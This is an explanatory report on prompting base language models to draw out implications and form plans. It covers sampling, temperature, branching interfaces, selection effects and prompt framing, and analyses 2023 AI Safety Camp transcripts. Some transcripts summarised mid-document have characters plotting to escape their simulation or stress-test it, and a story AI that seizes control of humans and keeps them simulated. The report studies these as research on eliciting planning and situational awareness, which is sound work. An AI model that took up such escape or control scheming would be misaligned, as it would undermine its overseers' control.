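# Prompting base language models to draw out implications and make plans

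## What a base model does, and what counts as a plan

A base language model is a neural network trained only to predict how a text continues. Its training text, mostly from the web, runs to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the finished model can continue almost any kind of document. It has not been trained to obey instructions, please users or reach goals, but it will write a plan when a plan is the likely continuation, as in the middle of a heist novel or a grant proposal. People who want plans from such a model without retraining it try to make a plan more likely by framing the prompt, supplying the opening words of the answer, choosing by hand among several drafts, or changing the rule for sampling words.

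### Writing one token at a time

The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words before it. In its running example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program draws one word, or token, at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. If it drew "all", the probability that "the" comes next is 0.77. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a set length. The starting text is called the prompt, and everything after it is the completion.

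The probability of a whole text x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the tokens before it. This is the chain rule:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … = ∏ p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

So "all the" follows the fragment with probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Any particular long completion is very unlikely, since even 100 tokens with probability 0.8 each have a combined probability of about two in ten billion. Someone who wants a plan doesn't need one exact wording, so the relevant probability is the sum of p(x) over every completion that contains a plan. A better prompt raises that sum because every later token depends on the prompt.

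Temperature changes the draw itself. Inside the model each candidate token has a raw score, u, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin give the rule for temperature τ as softmax(u/τ): divide every score by τ first. In terms of the original probabilities, that comes to

p_i(τ) = p_i^(1/τ) / Σ_j p_j^(1/τ)

If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 squares them to 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing by their total of 0.46 gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. A temperature of 2 takes their square roots, which gives about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 after the same division. As the temperature approaches zero, the program picks the most likely token every time, which tends to make text generic and repetitive. At high temperatures, it picks more of the many unlikely tokens. *The Compleat Cybornaut*, a 2023 guide to working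 with base models by hand, recommends temperatures from 0.5 to just above 1.0 and says that gibberish starts at about 1.5 for most uses.

Temperature never changes the ranking of possible next words. If the word that would open a plan ranks second, it ranks second at every setting.

### Base and tuned models

Most people have only used models that were trained further after the first stage, pre-training. Developers usually add up to three more stages. They train the model on examples of instructions with good responses, then on pairs of responses in which one is marked as better, then by reinforcement learning (training by reward) on problems whose answers a program can check. In this report, a tuned model is one that has been through any of these later stages. A base model's RL-trained counterpart is the same model after reinforcement learning.

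The difference shows when someone makes a bare request. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the textbook, reprint two failures from early work with GPT, OpenAI's model series. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. When the prompt asked for a French translation of "The small dog", the model continued in English, writing that the small dog crossed the road.

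These are poor answers but reasonable continuations, because a request on the web often appears in a list, such as a worksheet or an exam paper, where another request follows it. The simplest fix is to make the prompt look like a different kind of document. If the question begins with "Q:" and the prompt ends with "A:", an answer becomes the likely continuation, because the training text contains many lists of questions and answers in that format.

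Even then, the answer may not be meant to be correct. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, point out that good textbooks deliberately include wrong answers and then explain the mistakes. A base model that continues "Answer:" with a wrong option may be producing that kind of text. Tuning removes much of this doubt by adding a signal that base models lack. In the tuning examples, a special marker opens each response, and the response is always successful.

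The line between base and tuned models has also blurred. Many developers now add a late stage of pre-training on smaller, selected data, called mid-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pre-training and post-training. For some recent models, the data at this stage goes beyond the higher-quality unlabelled text, often mathematics or code, that Chan and colleagues describe. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a base model trained on 5.9 trillion tokens of general text and then on 100 billion more, which include mathematics and code problems, question answering and instruction following. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists 17 billion tokens of instruction data in the mid-training mix for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model whose mid-training used only samples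 with written-out reasoning, already in a chat format.

If a "base" model from 2020 produces a plan, it is fairly safe to conclude that plain web text taught it to plan. For a 2026 model, whether that conclusion holds depends on the mid-training data, which many developers do not publish.

### Four steps, from a fact to a kept plan

"Planning" is a loose word for what turns up in completions, and a scale of four steps makes it easier to say how far a given text gets. Suppose the prompt is the opening of a story:

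*The bridge at Orrin went in the night. Ilse opened the pharmacy at eight, as she always did. The van from the depot brought the insulin every Thursday, and three people in the village could not do without it.*

| Step | What the completion does | How the story might go on |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | Brings up a fact and leaves it there | From the door she could see the gap where the bridge had been. |
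| Implication-finding | States something that follows from the situation and that the prompt did not state | No van could cross on Thursday, so the insulin would not come. |
| Planning | Chooses and orders steps because they lead to a stated goal | To get it she would need Tomas's boat, so she would ask him first. Then she would have the driver leave the box on the far bank, and row over before dark. |
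| Follow-through | Acts, later on, on the implication or plan | (Two pages later) The box stood on the far bank. Ilse untied Tomas's boat. |

A sequence of actions is planning only if a goal orders them, so "She rang the depot, swept the floor and made tea" doesn't count. If Ilse plans to cross the river but puts it off because the water rises, the passage counts as follow-through, since she is still acting on her plan. If she rows across without ever announcing a plan, the passage counts as follow-through on the implication alone, so a completion can include follow-through without the planning step before it.

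A typical failure is a continuation like *On Thursday the van pulled up outside the pharmacy at ten.* The sentence is fluent and fits the prompt's weekly van, but it ignores the bridge, the worry and the boat. Nothing in the sampling loop prevents this. The written plan is only more text for later tokens to depend on, and the weekly van may influence them more. *The Compleat Cybornaut* reports the same weakness in GPT-3 and GPT-4, which could both produce statements of intention and planning but tended not to follow up on them over long interactions. This is an impression from practice, not a count, and the models are old, but it is still the reason to score follow-through separately from planning.

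### Character, model, memory

Suppose the completion does all four things well. Who or what has planned?

Ilse has planned in the sense that Sherlock Holmes deduces. She is a character, and the text describes her as planning. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) insist on distinguishing such characters from the model that writes them. Their example is a short story completed by the base version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior post that David secretly wants too. David sees the conflict, puts his ambition first and gives her a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues think it sensible to speak of David's goals and beliefs, but risky to speak of the model's in the same way. They also hold that the model must represent what Linda and David believe and want to write the passage. That is plausible,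 but the passage alone cannot establish it, since office rivals who write lukewarm references are a stock plot. On the four-step scale, David finds an implication and acts on it, but the story contains no ordered plan.

Separately, the model may be doing latent planning, in which an internal state already represents a later word or event and shapes the words that lead up to it. Researchers look for this inside the network, as in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), with tests as small as the choice between "a" and "an" before a noun not yet written. The model can write a character with an elaborate scheme while working out each sentence as it comes, or settle a rhyme word early in a poem where nobody plans anything.

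The plan may also be recalled text. Models can reproduce passages from their training data, including test questions posted on the web, so a score on those questions can overstate a model's ability. If a model gives a correct plan for getting a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, that is weak evidence that it can plan. Ilse's bridge is a safer test because the details are new, though the training text surely includes a story about a cut-off village and a boat.

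Chan and colleagues argue that base models can reach sound conclusions as by-products of patterns in wording, even on fresh material. Earlier research had traced how a model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to". The model finds the names, suppresses the one that has already occurred twice, and outputs the other. The same rule would complete "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" with C, the valid conclusion, because A and B have each occurred more than once. If the second premise were "All C are B", the rule would still give C, even though that conclusion is now invalid. One correct implication is therefore weak evidence of reasoning. The evidence is stronger if the model also withholds the conclusion when a changed premise no longer supports it.

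### Why anyone goes to the trouble

One reason to prompt a base model is to learn what it can do before further training. It may fail on a bare question because the prompt resembles a kind of document in which a good answer is unlikely to follow, so the test has to include prompts that make a good answer the likely continuation. Success with such a prompt suggests that the ability already existed and that later training made it dependable. The *Olmo 3* developers build on this idea by designing their base model so that post-training can easily elicit thinking, tool use and instruction following. Chan and colleagues are more cautious, and say that findings about base models can't be assumed to apply to tuned models without separate evidence.

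For problems with checkable answers, researchers put numbers on this with pass@1 and pass@k. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, and pass@k the chance that at least one of k samples is. If each independent sample is right with probability c, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − c)^k

If c is 0.05 on every problem, pass@1 is 5% and pass@64 is about 96%. The same average pass@1 can come with a much lower pass@64 when c varies between problems. If c is 0.1 on half of them and zero on the rest, pass@1 is still 5%, but pass@64 is only about 50%, because the model never solves the problems where c is zero. A high pass@k is useful in practice only if something can pick out the correct sample. A checker can do this in mathematics, but in fiction it usually takes a person, who then deserves part of the credit for the plan.

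The other reason is variety. *The Compleat Cybornaut* describes a community of users who prefer base models for their breadth, even though they are hard to steer. Some measurements support this preference. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measures how far the outputs of base and tuned versions of three models are from a target distribution, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. The tuned versions were further from the target by 0.15 for Llama, 0.26 for Mistral and 0.34 for Qwen. In OLMo 2, whose developers released a checkpoint from every stage, the distance rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321, 0.411 and 0.442 after successive rounds of tuning. The base models were not good at the task either, and all three failed both of the targets with five options. Matching a target distribution is also a different task from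 writing twenty different stories. But someone who reads twenty drafts to find one good plan needs the drafts to differ, and if a tuned model returns near-copies, its pass@20 will be hardly better than its pass@1.

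## Branching and selecting by hand: the 2023 experiments

A person can build a plan one paragraph at a time, keeping the best of several continuations and asking the model to carry on from there, instead of reading twenty full drafts to find a good one. A team at AI Safety Camp, an online research programme, worked this way in 2023. *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* (2023) lists eleven participants and six projects, all using code-davinci-002, which the pseudonymous researcher janus describes as the base model of GPT-3.5.

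One participant tried to get the characters in a story to work out what followed from their situation and then act on it. Chakrabarti (2023), in *Situational awareness example*, published the transcripts with running footnotes and warned that calling the sessions experiments "conveys an unreasonable confidence in their rigour or reproducibility". The warning is fair, but the transcripts are still useful because they show where a plan appears and where it gets lost.

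### Loom

The team used Loom, an interface that janus built for writing with base models. Loom requests several continuations of the same text and saves them all as branches of a tree. The user can continue from any branch, return later to continue from another, and edit or add to the text before going on.

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, described an early tool of this type for GPT-3. Their five test users produced stories equivalent to thousands of pages, and some users could get coherent and interesting passages "through curation alone", without writing anything. Stories also stayed consistent over lengths well beyond what GPT-3 could process at once, which Reynolds and McDonell attributed largely to the users' curation.

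They also considered where to branch. At many points in a text, a model gives one token a probability above 99%, and forcing an alternative there mostly produces nonsense. Their solution, adaptive branching, samples distinct tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, a 99% token gets a single branch. After "So long and thanks for", where the three most likely next words have a total probability of 0.92, the tool would open three or four branches.

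Most users instead read the completions and choose which to continue. In an appendix to *Cyborgism* (Kees and janus, 2023), janus calls this method "manual iterative rejection sampling". They generate a batch of completions, usually fewer than five but sometimes around a hundred, pick one, and branch again within about a paragraph. Their largest tree had about 10,000 pages, and its longest single path was about 300 pages.

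Rejection sampling is a standard technique in statistics. To draw from part of a distribution, a program draws from the whole of it and throws away whatever falls outside the part it wants. If A is the set of completions a reader would accept, and P(A) is the chance that a random completion belongs to it, then a reader who keeps drawing until something acceptable appears gets each acceptable completion x with probability

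p(x | A) = p(x) / P(A)

If one completion in twenty is acceptable, keeping only acceptable completions makes each of them twenty times as likely. A reader who stops after five tries and takes the best gets only part of this boost. The accepted paragraph then becomes part of the text the model continues, so it also changes the odds for everything after it. The user thus passes information to the model without typing anything, which is why *The Compleat Cybornaut* describes pruning as "implicit conditioning."

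### Trurl and Klapaucius

Base models quite often write characters who suspect that they live in a simulation. SSC Podcast (2022) reports janus's observation that this tends to follow a slip, such as a character in a Victorian story taking out a cell phone. A human author who wrote that would probably be writing odd science fiction, so the model continues the story that way. Chakrabarti complained that the characters didn't seem committed to what they had realised, and didn't discuss it further or act on it.

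So Chakrabarti wrote the realisation into the prompt as a dialogue, because base models seemed to follow a line of thought better in that form. Trurl announces that the charade is over and that the two of them are simulated. Klapaucius agrees and asks him for the single most important implication, framed as a question. If Trurl finds that too dull, Klapaucius says, he may instead propose some mischief to probe the edges of the simulation. Trurl begins his reply by declaring his appetite for such puzzles, and the prompt ends there. On the four-step scale, Chakrabarti has already supplied the mention and asked outright for an implication or a plan.

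Response 1 skips Trurl's answer and opens with Klapaucius in despair. Trurl proposes that they turn upon the simulation itself. Klapaucius objects that success would wipe out everything that is real inside it, and that nobody knows where the two of them would be afterwards. This objection is a good example of drawing out an implication, because it identifies a danger that the prompt does not mention and that bears on whether to go ahead. Trurl's proposal has a goal but no steps, so it is not a plan. The transcript ends after the two agree that the time has come.

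Response 2 barely gets as far as planning. After some talk about whether anyone can create a self-contained system, Trurl suggests that they find ways to measure self-sustenance and self-awareness, use them to reverse-engineer the situation, and so find a means of escape. The steps are in a sensible order and have a stated goal. Klapaucius offers to try it. This transcript also stops before any follow-through, so we can't tell whether the model would have kept to the plan.

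Response 3 is much longer, so it had room to carry out a plan. The constructors name their project "Dark Espousing", and a heading announces a prediction game. Its procedure has the form of a plan, in which they collect everything they know, make predictions, and estimate how much reality to inject. A later heading returns to the question of how much "real stuff" to put in and take out, so the topic lasts for several hundred words, but nobody ever makes a prediction. The dialogue ends mid-sentence, in a passage about the eigenmodes of a beam with a long invented name. The plan was still in the model's input at that point, because the prompt and response together fit within the 2,048 tokens that *The Compleat Cybornaut* gives as GPT-3's limit.

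Chakrabarti's assessment is similar. In the notes, Chakrabarti calls the first two responses "modest behavior in this direction" and sees some agency and planning in the third, but describes most of the third as nonsense that loses any thread of planning.

Chakrabarti also suspected that the third response came largely from memory. Trurl and Klapaucius are the heroes of Stanislaw Lem's *The Cyberiad*, two robot constructors whose inventions regularly get out of hand. In one story, Trurl builds a miniature kingdom, with subjects, for an exiled tyrant. A model trained on the book, or on the many web pages about it, could draw on its boastful rivalry, mock physics and machines that turn on their makers. GPT-3 could imitate Lem's style on request. *GPT 3* (2020), an account of early experiments with the model, includes a recreation of the verse from "Trurl's Electronic Bard". But a model can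 imitate a style without copying passages, and Chakrabarti did not search the book for matching text. Response 2 is the plainest of the three and the least like Lem, and it contains the best plan.

### The lawsuit from the future

The prompt for a second scenario did not mention simulation. In it, Blueshell and Greenstalk, named after characters in a Vernor Vinge novel, discuss a class action lawsuit. The plaintiffs are all the sentient creatures who might have lived in the future, and the defendants are the humans of the 2020s who designed the AI that ended life on Earth.

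Chakrabarti's appendix contains two branches whose first dozen or so exchanges are identical. In these exchanges, the AI, told to give great weight to human values, decides to control the humans and keeps them in a simulated world. The characters work out from this story that they are simulated too, when Greenstalk asks whether it means the two of them are and Blueshell confirms it.

The branches diverge after that. In the first, they argue about whether Greenstalk is real. Blueshell reasons that a simulated Earth could be imperfect without anyone inside noticing, so the Earth's imperfections are evidence of simulation. This is a poor inference, since a real Earth would also be imperfect. The branch draws out implications, but nobody in it proposes to do anything.

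The second branch goes further than anything the base model wrote for Trurl. The defence argues that the plaintiffs must never win, because proof that they are in a simulation would end the simulation and destroy them. Chakrabarti liked the argument but thought the model had probably memorised it from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's writing on simulation. The branch then describes a plan for the people inside to signal their presence to the outside world through the energy used on computation. They would do this by building an AI that excels at finance and making a great deal of money. Greenstalk asks whether any AI has succeeded in business, which is the closest the base model comes to following through on a plan in either scenario.

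Blueshell knows of one, the Net Profit Maximiser at a company called Turing & Co., and the conversation turns to its share price. Greenstalk complains that they are getting away from the original story, but they go on to argue about whether money or humanity is the real problem. The last exchanges repeat almost the same sentences about whether humans need money to be happy.

According to the appendix, Chakrabarti expanded whichever branches seemed interesting, well written or "semi-coherent", with no firm criterion. When simulation came up in one or two branches, about six levels into the tree, Chakrabarti expanded those. Chakrabarti also added a few extra prompts along the way, but was unsure whether they made any difference. The notes do not give the number of rejected branches.

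### Handing the story to ChatGPT-4

For Response 4, Chakrabarti generated completions with code-davinci-002, picked one that showed "a hint of agency", and gave it to ChatGPT-4, the tuned version of GPT-4, with further prompts. The two models' contributions alternate and are easy to tell apart by style.

Early on, a polished passage does what Klapaucius asked, which none of the first three responses had done. It frames the most important implication as the question of how the two of them can secure their existence and well-being within the constraints of a simulated reality. It then suggests paradoxes, loopholes and contact with the simulation's creators. Chakrabarti labels this "the proto-plan" in a footnote.

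The base model's narration is wilder. Trurl lists the prime factors of −1, Klapaucius divides by zero, and an audience of 1,281 votes on what they should do next, though the votes add up to 1,181. The winning option, with 1,083 votes, is a long sum of whole numbers up to 162. ChatGPT-4 continues the story without pointing out any problem and sends the constructors to investigate the sum. In a later passage, which Chakrabarti describes in a note as "plausible word salad", they build a bigger computer and a self-describing machine, escape, and lose everything to "a mighty vacuum".

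The whole dialogue of Response 1 follows immediately, word for word. Klapaucius's opening lament, that their own construct has reduced them to nothing, makes good sense there but very little after the original prompt, so Response 1 is probably an excerpt from this longer session. If so, the four responses are not independent samples, and the best implication in the set came after a good deal of other text had led up to it.

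ChatGPT-4 continues from the point where the characters agree that the time has come. Trurl says they must first study the simulation's structure, then find its weak points. The next several paragraphs describe tireless research and looming showdowns but no specific action. Chakrabarti noticed that the paragraphs nearly repeated one another and wrote that this was the moment to "insert a prompt to chivvy it along".

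The orderly steps appear only after that. Asked for concrete experiments, ChatGPT-4 lists seven, including stress-testing the simulation with heavy computation. Asked how Klapaucius, with internet access and excellent coding skills, might carry one out, it gives seven steps for exploring other dimensions. They begin with background research, continue with building and deploying a device, and end with drawing conclusions and developing a plan. When Chakrabarti asks whether anyone has made such a device, ChatGPT-4 replies that it is a fictional concept and a thought experiment. Finally, asked what it would do in the constructors' place, it writes a short Python program to test assumptions about the speed of light and two other constants over a hundred rounds. The functions that should create and run the tests are empty, so the program would test nothing, discard all three constants in the first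 round and print an empty set.

ChatGPT-4's part of the transcript scores clearly higher on planning than anything code-davinci-002 wrote, and hardly better on follow-through. The improvement has at least two possible causes, since Chakrabarti changed the model and began asking for concrete steps at the same time. The models differ in more than tuning, too. *The Compleat Cybornaut* cautions that GPT-4 had newer training data and was more capable than GPT-3, so the pairing says little about what tuning alone does. The base model, for its part, never got the request for concrete experiments. (Later work pairs two models more systematically.)

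### How much the choosing adds

Suppose a base model writes a planning step in 1 completion out of 20. By the pass@k formula, a person who reads five completions has a 23% chance of finding at least one such step. The chance rises to 40% with ten completions and to more than 99% with a hundred, the top of janus's range. If the person publishes only the completion they liked, readers can't tell how many the person read.

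The effect of selection builds up over successive passages. In a story of ten passages, each passage might have a 1 in 20 chance of taking the next step on the scale, first stating a plan and then, in some later passage, acting on it. A person who generates five versions of every passage, and keeps one that takes the step whenever there is one, will get stories that reach both steps much more often than someone who generates a single version of each passage with the same model.

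| Outcome within ten passages | One version of each passage | Best of five versions |
|---|---|---|
| At least one planning step | 40% | 92% |
| A planning step, then follow-through | 9% | 70% |

The fixed rate is a simplification, because stating a plan surely changes the odds of acting on it. But the table shows how a model that follows through on a plan in 9% of its stories could look like one that usually follows through.

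Ten choices among five branches select one of 5¹⁰ paths, or about 9.8 million. That is 10 × log₂ 5, or about 23 bits, as much information as the answers to 23 yes-or-no questions about how the story should go. This is an upper limit for those ten choices. A user who picks at random supplies no information, and one who chooses among near-copies supplies very little. But choices made in a branch the user later abandons don't appear in the finished path, so a count based only on the published text can be too low.

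Twenty-three bits is also little information compared with what the model supplies. If a machine typed tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, each token would take 15.6 bits to specify, so the 23 bits from ten choices would fix about one and a half tokens. No amount of selecting would get Response 2 out of such a machine. The model produces a fluent plan one time in twenty, and the person selects that plan for the story. Both contribute, but a measure of how often the model plans when left alone has to exclude the effect of the person's choices.

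Chakrabarti's notes do not allow that subtraction, because they give no count of rejected branches and the completion in Response 4 was chosen for its hint of agency, the property under study. Sharing transcripts adds further selection. The forum post *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* compares this to the file drawer in which scientists leave their null results, since people post the interesting transcripts and forget the boring ones. A reply to the post counters that selection can raise good samples from 1:100 to 1:1, but bad prompting and sampling can lower them from 1:1 to one in billions. A dull transcript from a careless prompt is therefore no better as evidence than a brilliant one that a user patiently selected.

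### Temperature, length and number of branches

*The Compleat Cybornaut* records the team's advice to generate five to ten completions at each point near the start of a tree and fewer than three a few levels down. The length of each completion is mostly a matter of taste. Longer completions take more time to read and can break the format of a dialogue, but they let a story develop. Generating text in longer completions also costs less, because it takes fewer requests and the model processes the whole text again for each one. If a promising branch gets stuck, the user can raise the temperature or generate more completions.

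Under this schedule, users do most of their selecting at the beginning, where the story's premise is set, and the least deep in the tree, where follow-through would have to happen. With two versions per passage, a user has about a 10% chance of seeing a step that the model produces one time in twenty. If users followed the advice, the schedule may explain some of the missing follow-through in transcripts from that period.

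Chakrabarti's temperatures ran from 0.75 to 1.35 and were mostly between 0.75 and 0.95. All but the top of that span is within the guide's recommended range. Later measurements confirm that there is a usable range between repetition and gibberish, but they place it at different temperatures. *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) describes a repetitive phase at low temperature and an incomprehensible one at high temperature, with the closest match to natural language near the boundary between them. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) drew 20,480 ten-token outputs at each temperature from Pythia 70M, a very small base model. For one prompt, the output barely varied below a temperature of about 0.02, was sensible up to about 0.5, and was random above that. For other prompts, many changes came near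 1. No single temperature is therefore right for every prompt, and Pythia 70M probably becomes incoherent at a lower temperature than code-davinci-002 did.

The lower end of the temperature range matters more for the lawsuit, which ended in a loop. *States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them* (2025) found that text from two models became periodic at low temperatures, with an abrupt change at around 0.8. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) counted endless loops in models' answers to questions about long documents. Loops were most common at temperature 0, and in eight of the ten affected models they became steadily rarer as the temperature rose to 1. They were also more common with longer inputs. A loop is therefore plausible in a long dialogue sampled at 0.75, though Chakrabarti did not record which temperature went with which branch. *Power-Law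 Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) describes temperature's effect on generated text as still not fully understood.

Temperature settings do not carry over well between models either. The camp's users ran ChatGPT-4 at a temperature of 1.2 to 1.3 because at lower values it kept returning nearly the same answer. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) tested thirteen open-weight models on short questions with checkable answers. It found that models tuned differently from the same base can differ greatly in how much accuracy they lose at higher temperatures. So anyone starting with a new model should run a few dozen samples at several temperatures before building a tree.

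There is better evidence for the preference for base models. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures a model's branching factor, the effective number of options it has for the next token. It averages the entropy of the next-token distribution over the length of the text and takes the exponential, so a branching factor of 3 means about as much choice as three equally likely tokens. It compares base and tuned versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3 and finds that tuning concentrates probability early in the text, where the camp advises branching most. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026), five base models and their tuned versions each had to name ten unrelated words, forty times over. Tuning raised the average score for a single list from 77.4 to 81.4 but reduced the number of different words across all forty lists from 296 to 97.

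*Intent Factored Generation* (2025) describes a more recent way to increase variety. The model first samples a short statement of what the text will convey at a high temperature, then writes the text itself at a lower one. On a task of writing Reddit comments, base models from the Qwen family stayed coherent at higher temperatures with this method and produced a wider range of meanings. The camp's users had a single temperature setting for both content and wording, so raising it to get a more surprising plan also made the sentences stranger.

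### What a controlled repeat would need

Researchers could repeat the experiment with Olmo 3 or another base model whose training data is published, which would let them search the data for passages of Lem and check whether mid-training included worked-out plans. They would need at least three versions of the prompt: the original, one with invented names in place of Trurl and Klapaucius, and one in which Klapaucius makes no request. If the model stops planning when the names are changed, much of the planning came from Lem. If it stops when the request is removed, much of the planning came from Chakrabarti.

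Each version then needs a large batch of unselected completions, generated at a fixed temperature and a fixed length that leaves several hundred words after any plan. About 430 completions per version would give an 80% chance, the usual standard, of detecting the difference between a 5% planning rate and a 10% one. Readers who do not know which version each completion came from would score all of them, including the dull ones, on the four-step scale.

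Measuring the effect of choosing requires a separate comparison between trees in which a person picks among five branches at each step and trees in which a program picks at random, with software logging every rejected branch. A third group, in which the person picks for good prose and ignores plans, would show whether literary taste alone favours planning. The order of the conditions also matters. MIT CSAIL has since tested a branching interface with fifteen participants, five of whom wrote a short philosophy essay after using a chat tool and then returned to it after exploring a tree of possibilities. All five revised their essays, but because the tree always came second, another session with the chat tool might have had the same effect.

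To test the hand-off, both models should continue the same base-model passage, once with Chakrabarti's follow-up questions and once without. The easiest of these four tests is to ask the base model for concrete experiments, ideally with a prompt that makes a list the likely continuation. This would show how much of ChatGPT-4's orderliness came from the questions.

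## Framing the prompt so that consequences get worked out

Every part of a prompt is evidence about what kind of document the base model is continuing. Asking for concrete experiments therefore helps only if the prompt looks like a document in which somebody answers such requests. Framing means choosing the wording, layout and supposed source so that the prompt looks like part of a document whose author works out consequences.

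### Prompts as evidence

Suppose that all text comes from documents of various types, d, such as novels, council minutes, exam papers and forum threads. The chance that completion y follows prompt x is then

p(y | x) = Σ_d p(d | x) p(y | x, d)

The first factor is the probability that a document containing x is of type d, and the second is the probability that a document of that type continues with y. A frame mainly changes the first factor.

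In an invented example, 2% of the documents that could open with the bridge at Orrin and the weekly insulin van belong to types that work out consequences, so the odds are 2 to 98. The user then adds a cue that is ten times as likely in those documents as in the others, perhaps a character asking what the loss of the bridge will mean. By Bayes' rule, the odds rise tenfold to 20 to 98, a probability of 17%. A second, independent cue of the same strength raises the odds to 200 to 98, or 67%.

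Even a document of the right type may not reach a consequence soon. Suppose 80% of such documents reach one in the first few hundred words, and 1% of other documents do so by chance. Each completion then has a 2.6% chance of reaching a consequence with the original prompt, 14% with one cue and 54% with both. With the original prompt, someone would have to read about 30 completions to have a 54% chance of finding one.

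The multiplication is only valid if the second cue is as informative alongside the first as it is alone, and often it isn't. The headings "Consequences" and "Next steps" tend to occur in the same reports, so the second adds little. If, among documents with the first heading, the second is only 1.5 times as likely to appear in the right ones as in the others, it raises the probability from 17% to 23%, not to 67%. Cues can also work against each other. An eminent author, a "top secret" stamp and a page of endorsements might each suggest a serious document, but together they suggest a thriller or a joke.

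The formula is true of any text drawn from a mixture of sources, so it doesn't prove that a trained network keeps track of document types, but there is some evidence that networks do something similar. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) uses the same kind of sum to analyse models trained on text from artificial grammars, some with labels describing the source and some without. The models trained with labels did worse than the others on short prompts without labels, which leave the source unclear, but better on long prompts, which make the source easy to infer. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found that a base model's internal states after different opening words correlate with different types of training document.

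Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, a tuned model, the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the chat format it normally receives. It closed the quotation mark and wrote the settings that end a programming notebook file instead of a poem, as if the sentence were a string stored in such a file.

### A dialogue in which someone asks

*"The bridge has gone," said Tomas. "So what happens on Thursday?" Ilse put down the ledger and worked it through aloud. "Well, to begin with,*

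In a written dialogue, a question usually gets a relevant answer, so framing the prompt as a dialogue makes the model likely to state an implication. Chakrabarti's Trurl and Klapaucius prompt uses this frame, as do the prompts that turn a base model into a simple assistant. Marks and colleagues mention one from 2021 that contained fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant, after which the model wrote the assistant's next reply.

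Dialogue prompts typically fail because the characters keep talking and drift away from the question. Each remark is a new cue, and a joke or an objection can affect the continuation more than a question asked forty lines earlier, as when the lawsuit dialogue moved on to share prices. The user can make Tomas ask again, but then the user is doing part of the planning. Even if Tomas asks only once what happens on Thursday, the user has already noticed that Thursday is a problem, and the model should get credit only for the answer.

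### Worked examples

*Situation: The school boiler failed on Sunday night. What follows: The classrooms will be too cold for Monday's exam, so the head should book the town hall tonight. Situation: The bridge at Orrin went in the night, and the insulin comes by van every Thursday. What follows:*

A few-shot prompt contains a few finished examples of the task and then an unfinished one. A long run of matching examples leaves little doubt about the type of document. It also sets the length, tone and depth of what comes next, which can be a disadvantage.

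Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, measured both effects. Their method, URIAL, puts a description of a helpful assistant and three examples in front of the question, about 1,000 tokens in all. The example answers follow a pattern: they restate the question, give a numbered list with details for each point, and end with a summary. GPT-4 then scored the responses to 800 instructions from 1 to 5 on several qualities. These are the results for Llama-2-7b:

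| Prompt | Helpfulness | Depth | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question in a simple template | 3.05 | 2.69 | 162 |
| Plain examples | 3.32 | 2.67 | 87 |
| Examples retrieved to resemble the question | 3.98 | 3.62 | 157 |
| URIAL, three examples | 4.22 | 3.88 | 200 |
| Tuned version of the same model | 4.10 | 3.91 | 247 |

Plain examples helped a little but made the answers shorter and no deeper, presumably because the examples were brief. Someone who wants a plan with reasons therefore has to write examples that contain reasons. The topics of the examples seem to matter less. Switching to a different set of three examples changed the average score of another base model, Mistral-7b, from 4.63 to 4.64.

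Another of their measurements suggests why so little text is enough. Lin and colleagues took answers written by the tuned version of Llama-2-7b and checked how the base model ranked each token. The base model ranked the tuned model's choice first at 77.7% of positions. Most of the tokens it ranked low were matters of style, including "Here are some" and the "1" that starts a list. The examples mainly have to supply this style. For planning, though, a token like "1" is more than a matter of style, since a list of steps may depend on it.

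These scores are limited evidence about plans. The examples are written in the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and GPT-4 was the judge, so it may have favored answers in that style. Human comparisons agreed with the GPT-based ones 87.8% of the time, which makes this bias less worrying but doesn't rule it out. URIAL was also weak on mathematics and code, and Lin and colleagues say those tasks and interactive agents may still need tuning.

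Examples also lose most of their benefit if they come from the wrong kind of task. In one test on a tuned model, accuracy on arithmetic problems was 17.7% with no examples, 27.0% with examples from a commonsense quiz, and 88.2% with arithmetic examples. Another problem is that a base model often continues the pattern after it finishes the answer. After the plan for getting insulin to Orrin, for example, it might begin a new line with "Situation: The lighthouse". A program can cut the text off at the word "Situation".

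### Reports and expert authors

*Loss of the Orrin bridge: report to the parish council. Contents: 1. What happened. 2. Consequences for the village. 3. Next steps. 1. What happened. The bridge collapsed at about two on Tuesday morning.*

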